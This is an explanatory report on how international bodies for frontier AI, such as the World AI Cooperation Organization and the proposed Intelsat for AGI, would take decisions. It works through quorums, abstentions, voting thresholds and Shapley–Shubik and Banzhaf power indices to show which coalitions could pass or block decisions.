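# Predicting which coalitions would decide in an international body overseeing frontier AI

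## International bodies for frontier AI and the ways they take decisions

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and the training runs that produce them. A few companies build these systems, and since 2023 governments and researchers have set up or proposed several international bodies to study, supervise or share in the work. Each body has a charter, the treaty or founding text that sets its membership, powers and voting rules. The charter also sets a threshold for each kind of decision, which is the number or share of votes needed to pass it.

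Anyone who knows a body's members and rules can calculate before a vote which groups of members could pass a decision. Whether one of those groups does pass it depends on what the members want, which of them usually side together, and what each would have if the body made no decision.

### What exists in December 2026

The United Nations has two bodies devoted to AI, both set up by the General Assembly in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments look for common ground. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that recent political attention to AI was unlikely to change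 anything material at the UN in the short run. The structure is already in place, and the only chance to review it comes in 2027 or 2028. Until then, a coalition that prevails in either body can determine only the content of a report or statement.

China has sponsored a separate intergovernmental body, the independent World AI Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). By November there were 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify, as 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported for the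 state news agency in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. The Foreign Ministry spokesman they quote described ratification as a step towards getting the organisation running, and said its focus was practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. The agreement's voting article will affect how the members spend their effort, but none of these aims gives the organisation power over a company that trains frontier models.

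The network of AI safety institutes, which are state bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities, is looser still. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists the network's members as of September 2024: the UK, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the EU's AI Office. Belfield thought an international agency might grow out of the network. Its members can compare test methods and results through it, but only a government with jurisdiction over a developer can order that developer to hold a model back.

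None of the three can bind a frontier developer. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN panel, told Stokel-Walker that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and with the few states where those companies are based. Two older institutions come closer. The UN Security Council can pass security resolutions that bind every UN member, but those states would then have to regulate their own companies. Two invited speakers made requests when the Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, asked for systems that would let states verify one another's commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The European Union goes further than any of these bodies. Its AI Act places legal duties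 directly on developers that sell in its market, but its reach is regional.

### What the proposed bodies would decide

Most proposals for a stronger body fall into three groups. One is a joint project in which several states build frontier AI together. Belfield proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies that would carry out frontier training runs at heavily secured sites. Cost is part of the case for it. Belfield expected that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times the computing power used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and that reaching that scale would take hundreds of billions of dollars. Intelsat for AGI, a January 2026 proposal from the research organisation Forethought, also describes a joint project, led by the US and with stated vote shares.

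Other proposals would create an inspection agency. Belfield's version, the International AI Agency, borrows from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Belfield's agency would check whether each state's own regulation of frontier AI met a common standard. A companion treaty would stop states that failed the check from importing advanced AI chips, so a vote on whether a country complied would also decide whether it could import those chips. Other proposals would have the United States and China agree to halt frontier development, and one of these is a draft agreement.

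A body with real powers would face the same kinds of decisions repeatedly, and its members would line up differently on each kind. One example is limits on training runs. Belfield reports that 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer carries out during training) had become the usual threshold for extra scrutiny by 2024. Regulators intended to raise the threshold over time so that it would cover only a few systems. In an international body, each increase would need a vote, and states that host developers just above the threshold would have an obvious interest in the result.

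A developer may have trained a model lawfully and still lack permission to deploy it. Under Belfield's scheme, regulators could demand more tests or stronger safeguards before allowing deployment. Members might also vote on whether to release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and a later vote cannot recall the copies, so a member that doubted the model's safety would have good reason to want a high voting threshold for approving release and a low one for refusing it.

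An international body would also have to decide which sites to inspect, how much notice to give, and what to do about a bad finding. At the IAEA, inspectors' findings go to a 35-member Board of Governors, which can refer a case to the Security Council but cannot itself act against the state. The body would also decide whether to admit new members, and each admission would change the vote count in all later decisions. If the members ran a joint project that earned money, they would have to decide how to divide it.

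Charters rarely apply one voting rule to every decision. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review that relied partly on language models, finds that the strictest rules usually apply to money, security and amendments to the charter. For example, the Council of the International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, needs two-thirds of all members and a majority in each of four chambers for most matters of substance, but must be unanimous to distribute benefits. Rules for the same decision also differ between bodies. The World Trade Organization admits a new member by a two-thirds vote, while ITER, the seven-member project to build an experimental fusion reactor, requires unanimity. Because one body can use several rules, a forecast of who could change a limit on training runs may be useless for predicting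 who could change the division of profits.

### Four voting rules and what each costs

Unanimity requires every member to agree, or at least none to object, so any member can block a decision. Turkey used this power in March 2011 in NATO, which decides by consensus. France wanted the coalition that had begun bombing Libya to keep political control of the campaign. Turkey wanted NATO to take over, and it blocked NATO's planning while France resisted. Blake and Payton (2015) use the episode in *Balancing design objectives* to show how much the choice of decision rule can matter.

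Under majority rule, each member has one vote and a proposal passes if more than half support it. A supermajority rule sets a higher threshold, commonly two-thirds or three-quarters. Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes, often in proportion to the money they contribute, and can be combined with any threshold. For example, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) requires 70% of weighted votes for investment decisions and 85% to change its charter.

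Raising the voting threshold means that more states have to agree, so decisions take more time and bargaining, but fewer states can be outvoted and left with a policy that harms them. *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) calls the time and bargaining "decision costs" and the harm to outvoted states "exploitation costs". Under unanimity, no state can be outvoted, but any one state can hold up a decision.

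Posner and Sykes predict that states with similar interests will accept lower voting thresholds, because a state that is outvoted still gets something close to what it wanted. By that reasoning, a body that included states with and without frontier developers would tend to choose a high threshold, and so would be slow to make decisions in a fast-moving field. Posner and Sykes find every existing voting system unsatisfactory in some way. They suggest quadratic voting, in which members buy votes at a total cost that rises with the square of the number bought, but they doubt that any organisation will adopt it soon.

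Some evidence suggests that states weigh the risk of being outvoted. Australia was the only developed country among the founders of the International Bauxite Association, a group of aluminium ore producers. It wanted decisions to require unanimity, and the other founders agreed in order to secure its membership, as Blake and Payton recount. States also have less need for a clause that lets them leave an organisation if they can block decisions they dislike. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, a summary of research on founding treaties, reports that such clauses are present in 57% of organisations where a majority of equal votes decides, compared with 41% of those that require unanimity.

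Most theories of voting assume that the losers will comply, but nobody can force a sovereign state to follow a collective decision. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* models voting without that assumption to explain why unanimity is so widespread. The intuition is that a state that could have blocked a decision, and chose not to, has little reason to defy it afterwards. A government might be able to secretly break an agreement to limit training runs, so for such an agreement the better compliance under unanimity could justify considerable delay.

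A state that supplies most of the money or chips is more willing to join if votes are weighted by contribution. Small members can then expect to be outvoted more often, and Blake and Payton argue that they will be less inclined to comply when they are.

Drawing on Blake and Payton's data, Forethought estimates that around 45% of postwar intergovernmental organisations use majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting. The data cover 266 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. For each one, Blake and Payton recorded only the rule that its highest body used for ordinary matters of substance at the founding, so the shares leave out the special thresholds that many charters set for money or amendments. The shares are also a poor guide to any particular AI body until one knows what kind of body it is. Weighted voting is typical of development banks and commodity trade organisations,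 where members' paid-in capital or trade volumes are easy to measure. Security organisations are more likely to use unanimity. An AI body would look more like a bank if it were a joint project with paid-in shares, and more like a security pact if it were a treaty to restrain training.

Many organisations hardly ever vote. Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, coded the rules of 219 organisations and found an abrupt and widespread rise in decision by consensus, in which talks go on until nobody formally objects. Blake and Payton argue that members still know how a formal vote would come out, and bargain accordingly. At the IMF, consensus usually means that the directors in favour already hold enough votes to win, so opponents see little use in forcing a count. Counting votes therefore seems useful even for an AI body that decides by consensus, provided its charter allows a vote if talks fail.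 Where a charter provides for no vote, consensus is close to unanimity.

### Three members and 100 votes

Suppose member A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a decision needs 51.

A winning coalition is a group of members whose votes together are enough to pass a decision. Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a decision needs 51. A and B form a winning coalition with 99 votes, as do A and C with 51, and all three together with 100. B and C have only 50 votes and fail, as does A alone. The two pairs that include A are minimal winning coalitions, meaning that each would fail if either member left. The group of three is not minimal, because it would still win without B or without C.

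A blocking coalition is a group without whose support no decision can pass. B and C together form one, since A cannot reach 51 alone. A can block alone, which makes it a veto player, a member whose consent every decision needs.

B has 49 times as many votes as C, but the two are equally useful to A, which needs one more vote and can get it from either. If either asks for a large concession in return for its support, A can turn to the other. With this threshold, B's extra 48 votes give it no more voting power, because they don't let it do anything that C cannot. B may still have money or chips that A wants, but that is a separate source of influence.

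The result depends heavily on the threshold, as the table shows for the same three members.

| Votes needed | Minimal winning coalitions | Members that can block alone |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | A and B; A and C | A |
| 52 to 99 | A and B | A and B |
| 100 | A, B and C | A, B and C |

Raising the threshold from 51 to 52 gives B a veto and means C's vote can no longer affect the outcome, although each member has the same number of votes as before. At 100, C can block a decision as effectively as A. At 50, A could pass a decision alone, and B and C could together pass the opposite one, which is why majority rules require more than half.

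At ITER, the European Union has 45.6% of the votes, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States have 9.1% each. If a simple majority of those votes decided, the EU would need only one partner to win, with 54.7% between them. The other six could win without the EU only if they all voted together, since they have 54.6% as a group and 45.5% if one drops out. The EU would be by far the strongest member under that rule but would not have a veto. However, ITER requires unanimity on the budget, the choice of Director-General and changes to cost sharing, so a member with 9.1% of the votes can block those decisions just as the EU can.

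## Reading a charter to find which groups can pass or block a decision

The calculations for ITER assumed that every member attends and votes yes or no. In most real votes, some members are absent and others abstain. Charters differ on how much an absence or an abstention hurts a proposal, so two bodies that both require "two-thirds" can need very different groups to reach it.

Answering seven questions is enough to work out the groups under most charters:

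1. Which organ takes the decision, and who sits on it?
2. How many votes does each member have, and can a member lose them?
3. How many members must attend before the organ can act? This number is the quorum.
4. What is the threshold a share of: all members, those present, or only those that vote?
5. Does an abstention count as a vote?
6. Which decisions have rules of their own?
7. What happens if the members reach no decision?

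An analyst can easily count votes in the wrong organ. All the IAEA's members meet in a General Conference, but the smaller Board of Governors handles inspectors' findings, so counting friendly governments across the whole agency would not predict how the Board responds to a finding.

Treaties typically give each member state one vote, often without saying so explicitly (Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love, 2024, *Voting rights in treaties*). Some require a state to have an accredited representative present to vote, and a few bar a representative from voting for more than one state. The main exceptions to one vote per state involve regional organisations such as the EU. Under the UN climate convention, the EU may cast one vote for each of its member states that has joined the treaty, but only if none of those states votes for itself. Members can also lose their votes. For example, a UN member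 that owes two full years of contributions can lose its vote in the General Assembly.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization's members, organs and money

In July, the first 29 members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) signed the agreement that serves as its charter. They included Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight of the nine that followed, all on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica.

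A legal commentary by Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, describes the main articles of the WAICO agreement. The agreement creates only two organs, a Council and a Secretariat, and the Council takes the decisions. All members appear to sit on the Council, since its quorum is a share of all member states. WAICO would then have no equivalent of the IAEA's smaller Board. The Council can set up subsidiary bodies. It also elects a Chairperson at its annual plenary session, taking geographical balance into account, but the agreement does not define the Chairperson's powers.

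The Council sets each member's annual contribution. The scale follows the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services, which has ten classes and an additional one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a state's level of development and its capacity to pay. A higher contribution does not appear to give a member extra votes, because members count equally under the voting article. China's vote would count the same as Dominica's even if China ends up paying the most.

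WAICO can also take money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals. The Council must approve these contributions, and they must not distort the organisation's purposes. Cooperative projects may bring in revenue too.

### How many votes the Council needs

Under Article 7, as Magliveras describes it, the Council can act only if at least two-thirds of all members attend. It first seeks consensus. If consensus "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting.

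If the 29 original signatories have all ratified and are the only members, the quorum is 20, since two-thirds of 29 is 19.33. If exactly 20 members attend and all of them vote, a proposal needs 14 votes, since two-thirds of 20 is 13.33. Magliveras puts the number at 13, but a vote of 13 to 7 would fail because 13 is only 65% of 20.

With all 38 founding members, the quorum is 26, and 18 votes pass a proposal if 26 members vote. The table gives the same calculations for four sizes of Council, assuming nobody abstains.

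| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | No votes that block it then | Votes needed if all attend | No votes that block it then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 7 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 9 | 26 | 13 |

Attendance therefore matters about as much as membership. In a Council of 38, a group of 18 is less than half the members, but if enough others are absent, it can carry a decision that formally needs two-thirds. If everyone came, the group would fall eight votes short. A forecast needs an estimate of which members will send a delegate.

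Members can also block a decision by staying away. If 13 members of a 38-member Council are absent, the other 25 are one short of a quorum. Those 13 could also have blocked the proposal by attending and voting no, so the boycott gains them nothing. Leaving can help opponents when attendance is already low. With exactly 26 members present, it takes nine no votes to defeat a proposal, but a single member could stop the vote by walking out. This works only if the rules require a quorum at the time of the vote and not just when the session opens. Magliveras expects the Council's rules of procedure to settle arrangements that the agreement leaves open, and these would have to include when a quorum is required.

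### Why an abstention can be worth more than a vote

The phrase "present and voting" usually leaves out members that abstain. The UN General Assembly's rules of procedure, for example, treat them as not voting. Magliveras does not discuss how WAICO treats abstentions. If its Council adopts the usual definition, each abstention reduces the total used to calculate a two-thirds majority. If 20 members are present and three abstain, 12 of the remaining 17 votes are enough to pass a decision. With six abstentions, 10 votes are enough, and with nine abstentions, 8 are enough.

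The proposal passes if there are at least twice as many yes votes as no votes, however many members abstain. With Y yes votes and N no votes, the two-thirds requirement is Y ÷ (Y + N) ≥ 2/3, which simplifies to Y ≥ 2N.

A proposal's sponsor therefore gains more by persuading an opponent to abstain than by persuading an abstainer to vote yes. Suppose 26 members attend, with 14 in favour, nine against and three abstaining. The sponsor needs 18 yes votes to overcome nine no votes. If all three abstainers voted yes, the proposal would still fail, 17 to 9. If two of the nine opponents abstained instead, it would pass, 14 to 7. A government that has criticised the proposal in public would probably also find it easier to abstain than to vote yes.

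Nine members could block that proposal if they all voted no. If some of them dislike it but don't want to offend the sponsor, they may not vote no, and a group that looked large enough beforehand may fail to block it.

### Two-thirds of what?

A two-thirds threshold can mean two-thirds of all members, of those present or of those voting. For example, 26 members of a 38-member Council might attend, with 15 voting yes, five voting no and six abstaining.

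| Two-thirds of | Votes needed | Result with 15 yes votes |
|---|---|---|
| All 38 members | 26 | Fails |
| The 26 members present | 18 | Fails |
| The 20 members voting | 14 | Passes |

Under WAICO's wording, on the usual definition, only a no vote counts against a proposal. If the threshold were a share of the members present, an abstention would have the same effect as a no vote, but an absence would not. If it were a share of all members, an absence would have that effect too. With only 26 members in the room, every one of them would then have to vote yes, so any of them could block the proposal.

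If 13 WAICO members attend and abstain, the other 25 can still pass a proposal with 17 votes under the threshold as worded. Someone who read the threshold as a share of all members would expect the abstentions to block the proposal, and would mistake undecided members for a blocking coalition.

Some charters require a fixed number of votes rather than a share. The UN Security Council needs nine affirmative votes from its 15 members to make a decision, regardless of how many attend. An abstention by one of the ten elected members therefore has the same effect on a proposal as a no vote. The five permanent members have vetoes, which need separate treatment.

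### The first members of the Council

All 38 founding members have signed, but signing alone does not normally make a state a party to a treaty that requires ratification. The Council's quorum depends on how many states have ratified, so the membership figure can mislead.

The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, in a decision that Beijing Daily reprinted. Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, then signed a decree accepting it, Anton Kazakov (2026) reported on 18 November in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* for the Russian news outlet Vesti. The decree instructs Russia's foreign ministry to notify China. The agreement enters into force after three ratifications, and acceptance normally has the same legal effect as ratification, so it will need at most one more ratification once Russia has notified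 China.

A Council of three would have a quorum of two. If two members attended and both voted, a decision would need both votes, because one of two is less than the required two-thirds. Magliveras argues that one vote in favour could be enough with two members present, but this is true only if the other member abstains and the rules don't count abstentions.

If all three attended, any two could outvote the third, so no member would have a veto, not even the country that founded and hosts the organisation. China and Russia could pass whatever they agreed on, whether or not the third member attended. If they disagreed, the third member would choose between them.

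This stage might be brief, but the Council could do a lot in it. It has to adopt financial regulations and set the scale of contributions, and it will presumably write its own rules of procedure. States that ratified later would inherit those choices and would need consensus or a two-thirds vote to change them. Once the Council had ten members, China and Russia would need five others to pass anything at a full meeting, and with 38 members they would need 24. So the two states could write rules at this stage that they could not later pass, or stop others from changing, on their own.

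Magliveras worries that a very small Council would amount to a bilateral arrangement. He presumes that the organisers want all the signatories to ratify at nearly the same time, but points out that nothing guarantees they will. If ratifications come slowly, a forecast based on 38 members will be wrong until all 38 have ratified.

### Consensus with a vote behind it

NATO decides by consensus and doesn't vote when consensus fails, so Turkey alone could hold up the alliance's planning on Libya. WAICO's Council also begins with consensus, but a member that objects can only delay a proposal, because a vote follows. If nobody abstains, defeating the proposal in that vote takes between nine and 13 no votes in the 38-member Council, depending on attendance.

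Suppose 30 members support a proposal and eight oppose it. Under unanimity, each of the eight could demand something in return for its consent. Under WAICO's rule, the 30 can win a vote, and they would still win by 26 to 12 if four of them switched sides. If a fifth switched, the vote would be 25 to 13 and the proposal would fail. The eight opponents therefore have little to bargain with unless they can find five more. The majority might still offer them a small concession, because a united decision looks better or because members that agreed to it are more likely to carry it out.

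Delay also has some value, which depends on who decides whether the Council has exhausted "every effort". If the Chairperson could decide this alone, one sympathetic to the majority could spare it months of talks. If the Council instead had to reach consensus before moving to a vote, the objector could block the vote as well, and the rule would work like unanimity in practice. A forecaster should check the rules of procedure for this detail before assuming that the two-thirds vote is available. The records of bodies with such a rule would show how often they go on to vote.

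### What the Council can decide, and what happens if it does not

WAICO's Council sets contributions, approves outside funding and admits members. Many charters have a separate voting threshold for decisions about money, but Magliveras mentions none for any of these decisions, so on his account the ordinary rule seems to apply to all three.

Admission deserves the most attention of the three, because it can take away a minority's power to block. WAICO is open to all states and sets no criteria for admission, but the Council must approve each application. At a full meeting of 29 members, ten can block a proposal. If the Council grew to 38, the same ten would need three allies. A majority that reached two-thirds on one occasion might therefore admit friendly states and permanently weaken its opponents. The opponents would have their best chance to resist at the admission vote, while they could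 still block it.

Otherwise, the Council's power over its members looks modest. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include matching supply and demand for AI among its members, building their capacity, coordinating their strategies and technical standards, and encouraging open-source development. Magliveras suggests it could one day adopt binding principles or guidelines without a new treaty.

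The clearest obligation is to pay contributions. A member must give at least a year's notice before leaving, and leaving does not cancel contributions it already owes. Two-thirds of the members voting could thus presumably raise a state's contribution against its wishes, and the state would have to keep paying for some time even if it decided to quit.

If the Council cannot decide, the default outcome applies. For an application to join WAICO, the default is that the applicant stays out. In a stronger body, the default could determine which minority gets its way. For example, in an AI body with 38 members and WAICO's voting rule, 13 members could block a decision if everyone votes. If an existing limit on training runs lasts until the members change it, 13 supporters can keep it against the wishes of the other 25. If the limit expires each year unless the members renew it, 13 opponents can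 end it.

A charter can also make approval the default. When a World Trade Organization panel rules on a dispute and neither side appeals, the members adopt its report unless they agree by consensus to reject it. The country that won the case can block that consensus alone. An AI body could treat its inspectors' findings the same way. A state accused of breaking a limit would then have to persuade every other member, including its accuser, to reject the finding.

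## Measuring what each member's votes are worth

Every member of WAICO's Council has one vote, so a forecaster can just count members. In a joint project with paid-in shares, members hold very different numbers of votes, and a member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence, as it was for B in the three-member example. A power index measures influence by how often a member's vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

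### Who would vote in Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes Intelsat for AGI in enough detail to calculate such an index. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote the proposal, expects many of its details to be wrong and does not plan to develop it further, but few proposals of this scale give any figures.

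Members would have votes in proportion to their equity, meaning their share of ownership.

| Holder | Share of equity | Can it vote? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only |

Forethought does not explain how the eight would divide their 15%. The calculations below assume that they hold equal shares of 1.875% each.

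Companies and individuals could buy shares and receive profits but not vote. The board would have a seat for each country that provided more than 1% of the investment. A country would be in good standing if it had not trained frontier models without permission or attacked a member. Such countries would receive their 10% without investing, so they presumably would not vote, and the calculations give them no votes.

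Most decisions would need a simple majority. The US could pass any of these alone, and nobody could pass one without it, whoever bought the remaining shares. Forethought accepts this because it doubts that the US would join on weaker terms. The nine founders would together hold 67% of the equity. When Forethought posted the proposal on the forum LessWrong, one reader mistook this figure for the Five Eyes' share of the votes and called the proposal a permanent world dictatorship by those countries. The reader was still right that the other members could not stop the US on most decisions.

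Some of these ordinary decisions would be very important. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, and the project could change that limit. Neither power is on Forethought's list of major decisions, so it seems the US could use both powers alone.

A major decision would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). This double majority would apply to the goals and values that developers train into the AI, the deployment of models and the release of model weights. Forethought's appended draft treaty adds to these major decisions the choice of a company to build AGI, the enforcement of the project's rules and amendments to the treaty. However, the draft requires only two-thirds of the votes, without the founders' condition.

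The founders would also have parts of the encrypted model weights and kill switches for the data centres, but a power index measures only voting power.

### Two ways to count decisive votes

Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, observed that a voting system can conceal a bias that its designers neither intended nor suspected. To calculate their index, imagine the members joining a coalition one at a time, and list every order in which they could do so. In each order, the member whose votes bring the coalition up to the threshold is pivotal. With n members there are n! possible orders, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The index for member i is

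φᵢ = (number of orders in which i is pivotal) ÷ n!

For A, B and C, with 50, 49 and 1 votes and a threshold of 51, there are six orders.

| Order | Running total of votes | Pivotal member |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50, 99 | B |
| A, C, B | 50, 51 | C |
| B, A, C | 49, 99 | A |
| B, C, A | 49, 50, 100 | A |
| C, A, B | 1, 51 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 50, 100 | A |

A is pivotal in four of the six orders, so its Shapley–Shubik index is 2/3. B and C have 1/6 each.

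The Banzhaf index ignores the order. For each member, count the coalitions that lose without it but win once it joins. Each of these is a swing, and sᵢ is the number of swings for member i. The index is

βᵢ = sᵢ ÷ (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

A has three swings, because it can join B, C or both. B and C have one each, when either joins A alone. The Banzhaf index is therefore 3/5 for A and 1/5 each for B and C. *Voting power*, an online explanation of the two indices, gives the example of three members with 49, 49 and 2 votes. If a decision needs a majority, any two can win, so each member has a third of the power.

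A member can also have votes but no power. Luxembourg had no power in the Council of Ministers of what is now the EU from 1958 to 1972 (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003, *A Priori Voting Power*). France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, Luxembourg had one, and a decision needed 12. Because the other five members each had an even number of votes, any group of them had either at least 12 votes without Luxembourg or at most 10, which Luxembourg's vote could only raise to 11.

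Both indices assume that every member votes yes or no. They would miss the effect of abstentions in a body such as WAICO's Council.

### The founders' power over major decisions

Before any shares are sold, the nine founders would be the only voters. They would hold 67% of the equity, so the US, with 52%, would have 77.6% of the votes (52 ÷ 67). That is more than two-thirds, but the US would still need five other founders to make six. The other eight could not pass anything without the US because they would have only 22.4% of the votes. A coalition would therefore win if it included the US and at least five of the other eight.

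In a random order of the nine founders, the US is pivotal if at least five others come before it. This happens when it is sixth, seventh, eighth or ninth, so its Shapley–Shubik index is 4/9. The other eight share the remaining 5/9 equally, so each has 5/72.

For the Banzhaf index, the US has one swing for every group of five or more that the other eight can form. There are 56 groups of five, 28 of six, 8 of seven and 1 of eight, which makes 93. Any other founder has a swing when the US and exactly four of the remaining seven are already in favour, which can happen in 35 ways. The eight have 280 swings between them, so the total is 373. The index is 93/373 for the US and 35/373 for each of the others.

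The US has 44.4% of the power over major decisions by the Shapley–Shubik index and 24.9% by the Banzhaf index. Each of the other founders has 6.9% by Shapley–Shubik and 9.4% by Banzhaf. By either index, the US has much less power than its share of the votes suggests, and each of the other founders has much more than its 2.8% share.

These results would be the same if the eight held unequal shares. The US already has enough votes and needs the others only to reach the required number of founders, so New Zealand's agreement is as useful to it as Japan's.

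### Two-thirds of which total?

Forethought does not say which total the two-thirds threshold for major decisions applies to. The calculation above applied it to the votes that the founders hold, but it could instead apply to all equity, including non-voting and unsold shares. A decision would then need 66.7% of the equity, and the nine founders have 67%. If any one of the eight smaller founders refused, the rest would have only 65.1%. All nine would have to agree, so each would have an index of 1/9 by either method.

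How the eight divide their 15% does matter in this case, because the founders have only a third of a percentage point to spare. If the shares followed the size of each economy, New Zealand's could well be smaller than that. The others would then never need its vote, leaving it in Luxembourg's position.

Under the draft treaty, if two-thirds means two-thirds of the founders' votes and there is no founders' condition, the US could make every major decision and amend the treaty alone.

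| Rule for major decisions, with only founders voting | Who must agree | Shapley–Shubik: US / each other founder | Banzhaf: US / each other founder | Combinations of votes that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of founders' votes and six founders | US and any five others | 44.4% / 6.9% | 24.9% / 9.4% | 93 of 512 |
| Two-thirds of all equity, with or without the founders' condition | All nine | 11.1% / 11.1% | 11.1% / 11.1% | 1 of 512 |
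| Two-thirds of founders' votes only | US | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 256 of 512 |

Nine members can vote yes or no in 512 combinations, and the last column gives the number that pass a proposal. The share of combinations that pass is what the sociologist James Coleman called a body's "power to act". His *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968) found that the UN Security Council was nearly immobilised under its original rules. Today 848 of the Council's 32,768 combinations pass a proposal, or 2.6%. The figure for Intelsat for AGI would be 18% if the US needed five partners and 0.2% if all nine members had to agree. These percentages show how much harder it is to act under one rule than another, but they do not predict how many proposals would pass, because governments do not vote at random and sponsors tend to avoid votes they expect to lose.

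The Banzhaf index is unsuitable for comparing a member's influence under different voting rules. If the rule changed from the US and any five others to all nine founders, Canada's index would rise from 9.4% to 11.1%, wrongly suggesting a gain in influence. The index measures only Canada's share of the swings, and there would be far fewer swings in total. To compare rules, Felsenthal and Machover recommend a measure that Lionel Penrose devised in 1946, almost 20 years before the American jurist John Banzhaf arrived at the same idea. It divides a member's swings by the number of ways the other members can vote, which is 256 here. By this measure, Canada's figure would fall from 35/256, or 13.7%, to 1/256, or 0.4%.

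In Coleman's terms, the change would still increase Canada's power to prevent action. When the US needs any five partners, 93 combinations of votes pass, and Canada could defeat 35 of them, or 38%, by switching to no. If all nine members must agree, it could defeat the only combination that passes. But its power to initiate action would fall. By switching to yes, it could make 8% of the failing combinations pass under the first rule, compared with only 0.2% under the second. A government that mainly feared an early release of model weights might prefer the second rule, while one that wanted the project to deploy safety tools quickly would prefer the first.

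### What other states would get for their money

Forethought proposes selling the remaining 23% in stages to pay for successive training runs. The proposal encourages China to join, so suppose that China bought the whole 23%. If only the shares of voting countries counted, the total would be 90 percentage points of equity, and a major decision would need 60. The US and any five other founders would have 61.4, which is enough without China. All the countries except the US, including China, would have only 38. The winning coalitions would therefore still be those with the US and at least five other founders. China would have an index of zero despite holding 25.6% of the votes, and Canada would keep its index of 5/72 with 2.1% of the votes.

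This depends on the eight holding equal shares. If the five founders that sided with the US had less than eight points between them, the US would need some of China's votes as well. That could easily happen if shares followed the size of each economy and the five were the smallest.

The same purchase would have a very different effect if the threshold were two-thirds of all equity. The US and five other founders would then need another 5.3 points, which China could supply. Without China, the US would need all eight of the others. The table shows how the indices would change for the same 23% stake.

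| Member | Shapley–Shubik | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 34.4% | 19.8% |
| China | 23.3% | 19.4% |
| Each other founder | 5.3% | 7.6% |

China would have almost as much power as the US by the Banzhaf index. The second-largest shareholder could therefore have great influence over major decisions or none, depending on how one undefined total is defined. A buyer would presumably ask for that definition before paying, but might still want the shares for the profits and the right to buy frontier chips.

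Because the threshold would be two-thirds of all equity, it would also matter who bought the shares. If companies bought the 23%, their shares would count towards the total but no company could vote yes, so all nine founders would still have to agree. If a state bought as little as 1.6%, its vote could replace that of any founder except the US. The other eight founders would therefore each have a reason to prefer sales to companies.

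Under the draft treaty, with only voting countries' shares counted, the US could make major decisions alone until other states had bought more than 11 points. The founders start with 67 points in total, including 52 for the US, and 52 is exactly two-thirds of 78.

### Whether to fix vote shares in advance

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* explains that voting rights in the original Intelsat depended on how much each member used the satellite system, so a member's share could change. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues for fixing each country's voting power instead. The argument assumes that the first project to build AGI might become powerful enough to act as a world government. Populations could then grow very quickly, through digital citizens or artificial wombs and robots that raise children. If votes were allocated by population,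 the country that grew fastest could take control.

Forethought also rejects one vote per country. Around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the US.

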